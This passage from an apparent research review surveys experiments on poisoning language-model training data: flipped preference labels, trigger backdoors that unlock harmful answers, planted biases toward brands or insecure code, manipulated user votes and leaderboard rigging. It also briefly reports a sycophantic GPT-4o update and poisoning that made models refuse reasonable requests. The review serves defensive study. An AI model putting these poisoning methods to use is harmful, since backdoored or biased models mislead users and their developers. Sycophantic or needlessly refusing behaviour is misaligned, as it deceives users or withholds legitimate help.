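Pathmanathan and colleagues compared informed selection with random flips. They trained three open models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) with DPO on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's public data on harmless answers. The main attack was a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers when a trigger appeared at the end of the prompt.

The informed attacker trains a model on the clean pairs and poisons those with the highest DPO score, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. A high score means training has made the model strongly favour the original winner. Reversing such a label creates a large error, which causes a large update to the weights.

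Pathmanathan and colleagues report that this reduced the data an attacker needs from 4–5% to 0.5%, or from roughly 1,700–2,100 pairs to 212. To measure harm on 200 test prompts, they had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). They also used a reward model trained on clean data to measure how much more harmful the answers became when the trigger was present.

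On the GPT-4 scale, the claim holds for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. The 212 selected pairs, 0.5% of the data, gave an average rating of 3.42, against 3.43 for random poisoning of 4% of the data and 2.93 for 5%. Random poisoning scored lower at 5% than at 4%, which suggests that differences of half a point can be noise. After two or three passes, the selected pairs scored below the random 4%, so the full reduction in poisoned data appeared only with longer training.

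The reward-model scale gives a less favourable picture. The figures below are the increases in harmfulness after five passes.

| Model | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Selection clearly helped, since poisoning a random 0.5% of the data had almost no effect on any of the three models. But poisoning a selected 0.5% had less effect than poisoning a random 4% in every row. On Llama 2 and Gemma, about 1% selected was needed to match 4% random, and on Mistral, 1% selected had more effect than 5% random. By this measure, one selected pair had about the same effect as four random ones, or somewhat more, rather than the eight to ten that the headline implies. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, about 43 pairs, selection made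 no consistent difference.

More elaborate selection methods did worse than the DPO score. Choosing the pairs that contributed most to the dataset's average gradient still beat random choice. Using gradients to narrow the top 5% of Mistral's pairs to 1% lowered the increase in harmfulness from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the selected pairs across different subjects didn't help either. The attacker needed only one number per pair, the DPO score, but computing it required a full training run on the clean data.

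The benefit may also depend on the training method. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that earlier backdoor experiments trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, and that choosing pairs by the gap between their reward scores didn't make poisoning more efficient there. They suspect that the two stages make a carefully selected attack less effective. Random poisoning was about equally effective under both methods, so an attacker who poisons pairs at random has less need to know which one the developer uses.

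### Harm without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral harmful on ordinary prompts by flipping labels alone. They had to flip about 25% of the dataset's labels (roughly 10,600) when they selected the pairs, and 50% (roughly 21,300) when they chose pairs at random. Few outside attackers could flip that many labels in either case, and they call 25% impractical. Adding a backdoor trigger to randomly chosen pairs worked much better than even selected flips without a trigger.

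If an attacker reverses 50% of the labels at random, the dataset no longer favours harmless answers over harmful ones on average. The model then loses most of what this stage would have taught it, which is different from learning to prefer harm. That could be enough for an attacker who wanted to remove safety training, but not for one who wanted to teach the model a particular view.

Making a model generally harmful is hard because almost every pair in the dataset trains it not to be. A bias that most pairs neither reinforce nor counteract should be easier to introduce, and the experiments on answer length suggest that it is.

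### Making answers longer

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers without making it less safe. Longer answers cost more, since many providers charge by the token. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset about safety, trained a reward model on it, and used that reward model to train LLaMA-7B.

The RankPoison attack starts with pairs in which the shorter answer won. From these it keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that the flips do little damage to safety. It then flips the preference labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. The random attack in this comparison also flipped only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so it too followed a sensible rule.

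The model poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73.1% of test prompts, against 57.1% for the model trained with random flips. Average length rose from 63 tokens to 86 with RankPoison and to 74 with random flips. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% in the clean model to 9.9% with RankPoison and 13.7% with random flips. Choosing which labels to flip therefore roughly doubled the extra length, with a smaller rise in harmful answers. When 1% of labels were flipped, RankPoison no longer had a clear lead.

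Two further tests separate the reward model's contribution to the attack from the rule's. In one, Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model with a public moderation model, which rates text for harmfulness. The attack worked slightly better, so an attacker could do without the clean reward model. The attacked model gave longer answers on 75.7% of prompts, and 8.3% of its answers were harmful.

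Without the safety filter, the attack produced longer answers on 82.4% of prompts and raised the average length to 116 tokens. This version uses no model. The attacker compares the lengths of the two answers and flips the labels of the pairs with the biggest gaps. It lengthened answers more than any other version, but the share of harmful answers also rose to 16.7%, which a developer might notice. The simple length rule was enough to create the bias, and using a model to filter for safety made the attack harder to notice.

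An annotator could apply that rule by eye, but could not rank every pair in the dataset before choosing, as Wang and colleagues' attacker could. An annotator who sees a few hundred pairs can choose only among those, and would have to either accept smaller gaps or flip fewer labels.

The method also changed the model's tone. After Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the share of the model's answers containing them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. They did not test random flips for this goal. They did repeat the length comparison on LLaMA-13B, OPT-6.7B and a second dataset, and selected flips again worked better than random ones.

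### When the attacker has the wrong model

Many informed attackers would have to work with a surrogate model, because commercial developers keep their weights secret. How much this weakens their attacks depends on how well the best choices for one model work on another.

DPO scores from one model look like a poor guide for an attacker choosing pairs to use against another. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the 0.5% of pairs that scored highest for each of their three models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of them, or about 47 of 212, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. Two random selections of that size would share about one pair, so chance doesn't explain the overlap between Mistral and Gemma. But they didn't train one model on pairs selected with another, and a pair outside Gemma's top 0.5% could still work better against Gemma than a random one.

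Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) did run that kind of test on code models in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. They planted backdoors in CodeBERT, a small model for analysing programs, on two tasks: recognising vulnerable code and repairing faulty code. The attacker inserted a trigger, such as a statement that never runs, into some training programs and paired those programs with the wrong answer.

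To choose the programs, the attacker briefly trains a scoring model on candidate poison and compares its output on each program with the trigger present and with the trigger masked or replaced by something harmless. Programs where the trigger makes a large difference stay in the pool, new candidates replace the lowest scorers, and the process repeats. In the white-box setting, the scoring model has the same architecture, training settings and data as the victim. Lee and colleagues changed one of these at a time. The table gives attack success rates for the vulnerability task with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

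| Scoring model | Trigger: rewritten constant | Trigger: inactive statement |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 60.4% | 89.6% |
| Matches the victim | 67.8% | 93.5% |
| Different architecture | 64.8% | 91.2% |
| Very different training settings | 64.4% | 92.6% |
| Same, but trained on a quarter of the data | 78.0% | 95.0% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that a mismatch in architecture lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3 percentage points. But the advantage over random choice was only 7.4 points for one trigger and 4.0 for the other, so the mismatch removed between two fifths and three fifths of it. These fractions are rough, because results also varied by several points from run to run. In this test, the attack succeeded more often with a quarter of the data than with all of it, and the researchers have no explanation for the larger increase.

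In the code-repair experiments, adding about 23 randomly chosen poisoned examples raised success more than choosing examples with a scoring model that matched the victim exactly. With 0.20% of the training data poisoned, about 93 examples, average success across five kinds of trigger ranged from 48% to 73% with random choice and from 61% to 88% with informed choice. With 0.25% poisoned, random choice reached 80% to 98%, and it beat informed choice at 0.20% for every trigger. Informed choice still helps an attacker who can't place the extra examples, and at the lowest poisoning rates it usually made success less dependent on luck.

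Informed choice could also do worse than random choice. In a third task, recognising whether two programs do the same thing, Lee and colleagues tested a scoring method from image research. For one trigger, the success rate with this method was 8%, the same as in an unpoisoned model, while random choice with the same budget reached nearly 100%.

### Why image attacks transfer less well

Research on image classifiers suggests a larger loss of effectiveness from using a surrogate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that attacks using a surrogate perform much worse, so they study only white-box attackers. They cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), who found that the success of poisoning attacks depended heavily on the test set-up and might not carry over to realistic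 conditions.

The difference probably comes from how the attacker uses the surrogate. In the image attacks that Xu and colleagues study, the attacker changes training pictures in ways too small for a person to see, and typically calculates those changes against a particular network. Another network may respond to them differently. In the experiments on preference data and code, the attacker uses the surrogate only to choose examples, and the poison itself is a reversed label or a visible trigger that any model can learn from. If the examples are poorly chosen, the attack usually becomes something like random poisoning, which can still work.

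The same distinction may explain why RankPoison still worked after a change of model while DPO scores overlapped so little. The moderation model classified answers as harmful or not, and most competent models would classify them similarly. A DPO score reflects how one model changed during one training run.

Full knowledge does not guarantee success, even in attacks on image classifiers. Xu and colleagues ran 900 white-box attacks, each meant to make a classifier mislabel one picture of a plane in a chosen way. The average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials, but 17% worked in less than 40% of them, even though the attacker had the same knowledge in each case.

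### Later work on preference data

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly developed the theory or studied different kinds of attacker, and nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons on a current large language model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious training platform that reverses labels on pairs about a chosen topic. The platform has extensive access, but an annotator could follow the same rule, which requires only a way to recognise the topic.

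Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested targeted flips on three preference datasets, mostly with log-linear models, with preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones. Their defence removes the pairs whose flips could move the gradient most, and it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on those pairs. Choosing pairs carefully can therefore make an attacker more predictable, a disadvantage that doesn't show up when attacks are compared without defences.

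For the largest models of 2026, it is unknown how much less data an attacker would have to corrupt if they knew the model. In the older experiments, this knowledge helped most when the attacker could corrupt only a little data and used a hidden trigger. For a bias that anyone can recognise in the text, such as length, a simple rule worked at least as well as an attack that used knowledge of the model.

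| Experiment | What the informed attacker had | What it saved or gained | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, robot tasks | The dataset and a network like the victim's | Little over distance rules at budgets of 1–5%, more at larger ones | Promote or demote one outcome |
| Wu and colleagues, product ratings | The dataset and a surrogate network | Nothing against a neural reward model, a little against a linear one | Promote or demote one product |
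| Wu and colleagues, language data | The dataset, with a clean reward model or Llama embeddings | Not measured against a simpler attack; 0.3% of labels was enough | Promote or demote one answer |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | The clean dataset, the same model and a full training run | About three quarters of the budget on the reward scale, up to seven eighths on GPT-4 ratings | Harmful answers when the trigger appears |
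| Pathmanathan and colleagues, without a trigger | The same | Half the budget, but still 25% of the data | Harmful answers to ordinary prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | The whole dataset and a reward or moderation model | Less damage to safety; a rule based on length alone had a larger effect | Longer answers |
| Lee and colleagues, code repair | The training data and a copy of the victim's set-up | Less than random choice gained from a budget 25% larger | A chosen faulty repair when the trigger appears |

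## Experiments on preference data by annotators and users who never see the model

The informed attackers in those comparisons could read the whole dataset, and many of them trained a model on it before choosing a label. An annotator on a data platform can do neither, and a user who clicks a thumbs-up button doesn't find out whether the developer used the click. How much these people can bias the data depends on how much of a training example they control. Some write the prompt and choose the label, some write the answers as well, and most can only ask a question and vote on the model's answers.

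### Annotators who write prompts and choose labels

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, modelled their attacker on the annotators who built Anthropic's public preference dataset. Such an annotator writes a prompt, receives two answers from a model, and marks the more harmless one. The malicious annotator asks for something harmful, ends the prompt with a secret trigger, and marks the more harmful answer instead. The attacker wants to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, the architecture or anyone else's labels.

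Hiring annotators would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 existing preference pairs. They picked some pairs at random, added the trigger to their prompts and swapped their labels. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and used the smaller reward models to train language models of both sizes by reinforcement learning.

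Poisoning a small share of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Trained on clean data, the smaller model scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. With 0.5% of the data (212 pairs) poisoned, this fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger and stayed at about 74% for prompts without it. With 5% poisoned, the figure for triggered prompts fell to 28%. Chance is 50%, so the poisoned model favoured the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. A developer who measured its accuracy on ordinary pairs would have seen no drop. Several other triggers worked about as well, and using a clean reward model to pick the most harmful pairs to poison was not consistently better than picking at random.

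The language model was much harder to corrupt. It responded harmfully to the trigger only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, or roughly 2,100 pairs, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. This is because, in the second stage of training, the reward model can only score what the language model writes. If the language model hardly ever writes a harmful answer, a reward model that favors harmful answers has little to reward. Poisoning more pairs helps the attacker because it strengthens the reward model's bias toward harmful answers and puts more triggered prompts into the second stage.

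That second effect depends on the developer using the same prompts in both stages, which Rando and Tramèr assumed. If the developer used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning, the language model would rarely encounter the trigger, and the attack would presumably need more data or fail.

The attack worked with 3% of the data poisoned when reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5%. It also worked with 3% when the attacker poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but poorly on other harmful subjects, so an attacker with a narrow aim can poison less data.

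Rando and Tramèr concede that poisoning even 5% of the data may be impractical. In a pool of 100 annotators who do equal amounts of work, five would have to poison everything they submit. The simulation also assumed that nobody checks the labels. But it understated the threat in one respect. The answers in the dataset came from other models, so the attacker couldn't look for prompts to which the target model sometimes gave harmful answers and sometimes harmless ones.

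### Attackers who write whole pairs

Anyone who contributes to a public preference dataset may be able to write the answers in it, and so doesn't have to wait for a model to produce one that suits the attack. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a contributor could make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable tone. The attack used no trigger.

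They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite good answers from the dataset so that each mentioned the name in the desired tone. They then built three kinds of preference pair. In the first, the rewritten answer beats a poor original answer. In the second, it beats a version that mentions the name in the opposite tone. In the third, the poor original answer beats the version in the opposite tone, which trains the reward model to score the wrong tone below not mentioning the name. They added 3,500 such pairs to the 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a poison share of 1%. They added 2,000 to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a share of 4.6%.

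Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked FLAN-T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones. They then ran three rounds of best-of-N, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

The poisoned reward models scored the rewritten answer higher than the good answer it was based on in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the tone. Their training data did not include that comparison. On clean pairs, they were as accurate as reward models trained without poisoned data.

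Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers that mentioned the name in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Attacks that promoted a name worked better than attacks that disparaged one. In ten of the twelve attacks that promoted a name, the model ended up praising it in at least 95% of its answers, while in five of the attacks that disparaged a name, the model ended up criticizing it in 3% or less.

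Testing would quickly expose a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, whatever the question. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could write pairs that confine the praise to suitable prompts, but they didn't try it. Their result is still striking compared with that of Pathmanathan and colleagues, who had to flip a quarter of all labels to make a model harmful without a trigger. The results differ partly because Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker could write text. The goal probably also matters, since very few pairs in any dataset penalize a mention of Coca-Cola.

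Here too, the attack depended on both stages of training. The language model had to write the poisoned answer sometimes, and the reward model had to pick it when it appeared. The attack succeeded whenever the language model mentioned the name in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its answers before the best-of-N rounds began. With one exception, it failed whenever the reward model preferred the poisoned answer less than 82.8% of the time. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned model's answers, it rarely chose one with the name unless most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend using different sources of data for the two stages, so that an attacker would have to tamper with both.

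### Does the same attack work on every model?

An attacker who can't see the target model can't be sure that an attack tested on one model will work on another. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same two attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using DPO for training and a trigger at the end of the prompt. Content injection poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by having a commercial language model slightly revise the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Alignment deterioration poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, which scores each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. In this second attack, the attacker only added the trigger and swapped the labels, so that the answer that was worse on one of these qualities was labeled as preferred.

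For content injection, success is the increase in the share of answers that mention the name when the trigger is present. Averaged over the four names, this increase ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points. Larger models were sometimes less vulnerable than smaller ones of the same family and sometimes much more vulnerable.

| Model family | Average rise in mentions, in percentage points |
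|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 8 (0.5B), 29 (1.5B), 16 (3B), 31 (7B), 78 (14B), 54 (32B) |
| OLMo | 10 (1B), 15 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 67 (7B), 12 (13B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 (6B), 1 (9B) |

A low score in this table doesn't prove that a model is safe. With the standard trigger, an ordinary short question, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla only 6 points more often. The increase was 97 points when Fu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a word that didn't fit the context. With the standard trigger, the same model mentioned Trump 86 points more often. Changing either the trigger or the target name therefore increased the effect more than tenfold, and an attacker can choose both without access to the weights. Fu and colleagues also found that triggers tend to work better when they clash with the surrounding text, and anyone can use that finding to choose one.

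The label-swapping attack had more even results. Across the 22 models, a separate reward model's score for the targeted quality fell by 13 to 33 points on average. Helpfulness and instruction-following fell most, and honesty fell by less than 12 points in every model. On Llama 2 7B, Fu and colleagues also replaced DPO with four other ways of learning from preferences. The average drop was 30 points with DPO and between 23 and 29 with the others. One of the four, designed to tolerate wrong labels, reduced the drop by little more than a point. Here too, an attacker would gain little from knowing which method the developer uses.

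Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the effect:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that mention the name, $r$ is the poison share, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and name. For Tesla and the small model Phi-2, $a$ is 93.94 and $b$ is −7.22. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 2.6. At 3% poison, the formula gives mentions in 1.2% of answers, close to the measured rise of 1.3 percentage points.

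They infer from this relationship that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula suggests the opposite for very small amounts. Raising the poison share from zero to 0.1% would multiply Phi-2's mentions by only 1.1, from less than one answer in a thousand, because an exponential curve is nearly flat at first. Exponential growth also can't continue indefinitely, and the fit is poor for the most vulnerable models. For Qwen1.5-14B, the fitted line gives about 6% at a poison share of 3%, but the main experiment measured 65%. The relationship may help developers see that risk grows faster than the poison share, but it doesn't let them predict what a few hundred pairs would do to a new model.

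The effect still varies between models when the attacker controls a larger share of the pairs or has a different goal. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), when 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI, the bias appeared in 30% of one model's answers and 7% of another's. An attacker who never sees the target model can therefore use a general method, but can't predict how well it will work.

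### Users who can only ask and vote

An ordinary chatbot user controls less than any of these attackers, because the model writes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a user could teach a model with only questions and votes.

In their main experiments, the developer trains on the votes with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and needs no pairs. Its loss is

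$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)\sim D}\Big[1-\sigma\big(v\,\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $v$ is $+1$ for an upvote and $-1$ for a downvote, and $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and its frozen copy on that prompt. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted answers more likely than they were in the frozen copy and downvoted answers less likely.

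In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the user wants the model to state a falsehood but can't type it into the answer. The user therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. A direct question won't help if the model always answers correctly, because the user then has nothing false to upvote. Ordering the model to repeat the falsehood won't help either if the model is certain to comply, because an upvote can't make that answer any more likely.

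A simple calculation shows why an even split is best. Let $p=\sigma(s)$ be the probability that the model gives the false statement, where $s$ measures how strongly it leans that way. The user gets the chance to upvote in a fraction $p$ of attempts. Each upvote trains the model to raise $\log p$, and

$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p$$

The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. If the user also downvotes the true statement whenever it appears, the push doubles, but the best value of $p$ stays the same. Hillel and colleagues partly attribute the advantage to the attacker selecting prompts where $r_\theta$ starts near zero. Before training, however, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $r_\theta$ is zero for every prompt, and the difference must come from the factor $1-p$.

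For the attack to work, what the model learns from this odd prompt must also affect its answers to other users' questions. In a second version of the attack, the user therefore added the ordinary question to the end of the prompt.

When asked to give the false statement, GPT-5 did so in 43% of 150 attempts and Qwen2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model used in the main experiments, gave it in 68%, sometimes with extra text around it.

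### What the votes taught

To set an upper bound on the attack's effect, Hillel and colleagues first inserted ordinary questions with upvoted false answers directly into the training data, which no user can do. These made up 10% of the 2,000 examples. After training, the model chose the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in reply to 93% of open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on votes can thus teach a model false facts as well as a style of speaking.

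They then restricted the attacker to prompts and votes, with the same 2,000 examples and the same poison share. They tried to plant facts about invented animals, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a tendency to write code that switches off a security check on web connections.

| Planted content | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | From 5% to 51%, or 65% with the question added | No lasting effect |
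| False financial news | From 34% to 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after the attack | 60% after the attack |

The multiple-choice figures are less alarming than they look, because the questions about animals offered two options and a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model went from rejecting the invented animal to answering at about chance. The 65% figure shows a real but modest bias towards the false answer. The result for financial news is stronger, even allowing for the model's poor initial performance.

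Open questions better reflect what people would see, since few users give a chatbot two answers to choose from. On open questions about animals and news, the model reverted to its original answers even when Hillel and colleagues used 5,000 examples and poisoned 40% of them. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, 5,000 of them poisoned, the effect was still weak, with the falsehood appearing in 16% of open answers. For the attacker who could write the answers, 200 poisoned examples had been enough.

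The exception was insecure code, which appeared in open answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, attackers who can only vote can more easily change a model's habits, such as which of two coding styles or tones it uses, than the facts it states. Insecure code is also the more practical danger, because the program still runs and its user may never notice the missing check.

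The training method mattered more than Hillel and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the experiment on invented animals with DPO, the effect was 11% on multiple choice, relative to the untrained model, and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but KTO had produced 51% to 65% on multiple choice. DPO therefore doesn't fully protect against the attack, but the main figures don't carry over to it.

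### Whether votes reach training

All this assumes that developers train on votes, and OpenAI has confirmed that it did. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of a failed update in April 2025, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models. The update had made the model behind ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

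OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so this signal probably amplified the problem. But the company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. It believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode shows that votes reached the training of a widely used model and probably influenced its behaviour, but not how large their influence was.

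Many ChatGPT users sincerely liked agreement and voted for it without any attacker's involvement. An attacker with an unusual aim would not have other users' votes to help, though on an obscure subject they might also meet little opposition.

The update also passed its tests before release. Its behaviour scores looked good, and users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after early use had made the problem clear. A bias that shows on ordinary inputs can get past a developer's tests, but in this case the public was exposed to it for only days.

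Other developers besides OpenAI have used such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on the heart reactions that users can attach to answers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns its users' interactions into reward signals and can produce a new version of its model every five hours. Such a short cycle could let an attacker quickly see whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one, which an annotator working on a dataset for next year's model can't do.

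### One user among millions

The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* differ greatly from commercial systems. The attacked models had only 7 billion weights. Hillel and colleagues also simulated the logs by assembling training examples from prepared statements and separately checking that models would give the false answer when asked to choose. Commercial developers may have safeguards that an experiment on open models can't reproduce.

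The tests differ most from real use in the share of feedback the attacker supplies, which was 10% in most of them. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025, so no individual could come near that share of ChatGPT's votes.

This protects the model only if the effect depends on the share of poisonous examples rather than their number. Hillel and colleagues argue that it depends on the number. In the test with financial news, 100 poisonous examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false story 73% of the time when 10,000 clean examples accompanied them. In their explanation, the poisonous votes all push in one direction, while most clean votes concern other matters and don't cancel them.

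That is plausible, but the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on which the model started at 34%, and the tests used at most 10,000 clean examples. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on 1 million. At that size, 100 poisonous reactions might still be enough if only the count matters, but an attacker would need about 10,000 to match the lowest share in these tests if the share matters. Nobody has tested voting attacks at that size, so estimates of how many reactions a single determined user would need can differ by a factor of 100.

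Such an attacker has more influence because honest users rarely vote. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Someone who hearts every message therefore leaves as many hearts as 1,000 people who chat equally often and react at the average rate. Meta also oversampled the hearts to make up 10% of the reward model's training examples. The researchers did little filtering and knowingly kept adversarial examples, because removing unsafe ones with a classifier had helped only marginally.

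Other parts of Meta's design limit what one voter can do. The hearts influenced the language model through a reward model, and Rando and Tramèr had found that a backdoor can be lost between the reward model and the language model. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, which were both based on data from paid annotators. In live trials, the version with the higher weight received 28% more hearts than the one without this reward. Its tone also became bubblier, and heavy optimisation for hearts could lead a model to end its answers with repetitive affectionate farewells. As with ChatGPT, a preference common to many users clearly changed the model's manner, but these trials don't show whether a few coordinated users could do the same.

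### Votes on public comparison sites

Chatbot companies collect votes, and so do sites such as LMArena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. The rankings affect publicity and investment, so a company has a reason to rig them even if it has no interest in poisoning anyone's training data.

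Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated three ways to do this on about 100,000 published votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, the attacker votes for the target model when it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models shown, because a loss to a weak model lowers the target's rivals in the ranking. Adding votes equal to 10% of the total in this way raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which recalculates the ranking to find the most useful vote each time, raised them by up to 20. Many models needed fewer than 2,000 extra votes, or 2% of the total, to gain two or three places.

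To vote this way, the attacker has to recognise the unnamed models, which is easier with access to their weights. Fleisig and colleagues identified open models by calculating how likely each one was to write the displayed answer, and they were right more than 80% of the time. For closed models, they could only compare the answer with a new one from each candidate, and they were right about 40% to 50% of the time, which was still better than chance.

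Strategic prompting avoids the problem. The attacker finds a subject or language in which the target does unusually well, asks only about that, and votes honestly. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th through prompts in Hungarian. As few as 500 prompts could change a ranking. For the third method, strategic nomination, the attacker must be able to enter models on the site. The attacker adds copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Prompting and nomination together raised one model by 45 places, the largest jump in the study, but only nine models gained more than ten places this way.

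For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to manipulate a live site. They found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main ranking of text models has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000 votes. Smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the dataset used in the simulation.

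The manipulation can also outlast the ranking, because other people reuse the data. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if researchers later test new models on the site's prompts, a set skewed towards the target's strengths will favour similar models, though they didn't measure this effect. If a developer trained a reward model on the votes, the votes for the worse model, which are often label flips, would affect it as other flips do. The honest votes on Hungarian prompts are correct labels, so a check for wrong labels wouldn't remove them, but they would mostly teach the reward model more about Hungarian than the developer intended.

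## Experiments on instruction-tuning data

A user who can only vote has to wait for the model to write something worth upvoting. Someone who contributes to an instruction-tuning dataset writes the answer as well as the request, and training makes that answer more likely however rarely the model gave it before. The loss at this stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

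where $D$ is now a set of requests $x$ and answers $y$. If a false answer appears 1% of the time, one written example does as much, on average, as 100 attempts at voting. This fits the voting experiments on invented animals, where 200 planted answers changed what the model said and thousands of poisoned votes hardly did.

Access to instruction-tuning data is very useful to an attacker. Most of the experiments since 2023 suggest that an attacker with this access needs to know little about the model.

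### The first attacks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, planted backdoors triggered by a name or phrase. With as few as 100 poisoned examples, they could make a model treat text containing the phrase as negative, or produce useless output, across hundreds of tasks that weren't in its training data. They chose the examples by approximating the target model with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. An attacker could build such an approximation on a laptop. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

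In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Shu, Wang and colleagues used another language model to write the poisoned answers. The attacker takes an ordinary request, adds an instruction such as to mention a certain brand, and has the second model answer. The attacker then deletes the added instruction and keeps the original request with the slanted answer. The poisoned answers read naturally because a capable model wrote them. Shu and colleagues poisoned up to 10% of about 52,000 examples. They made models name a fast-food chain and, in a separate attack, refuse reasonable requests.

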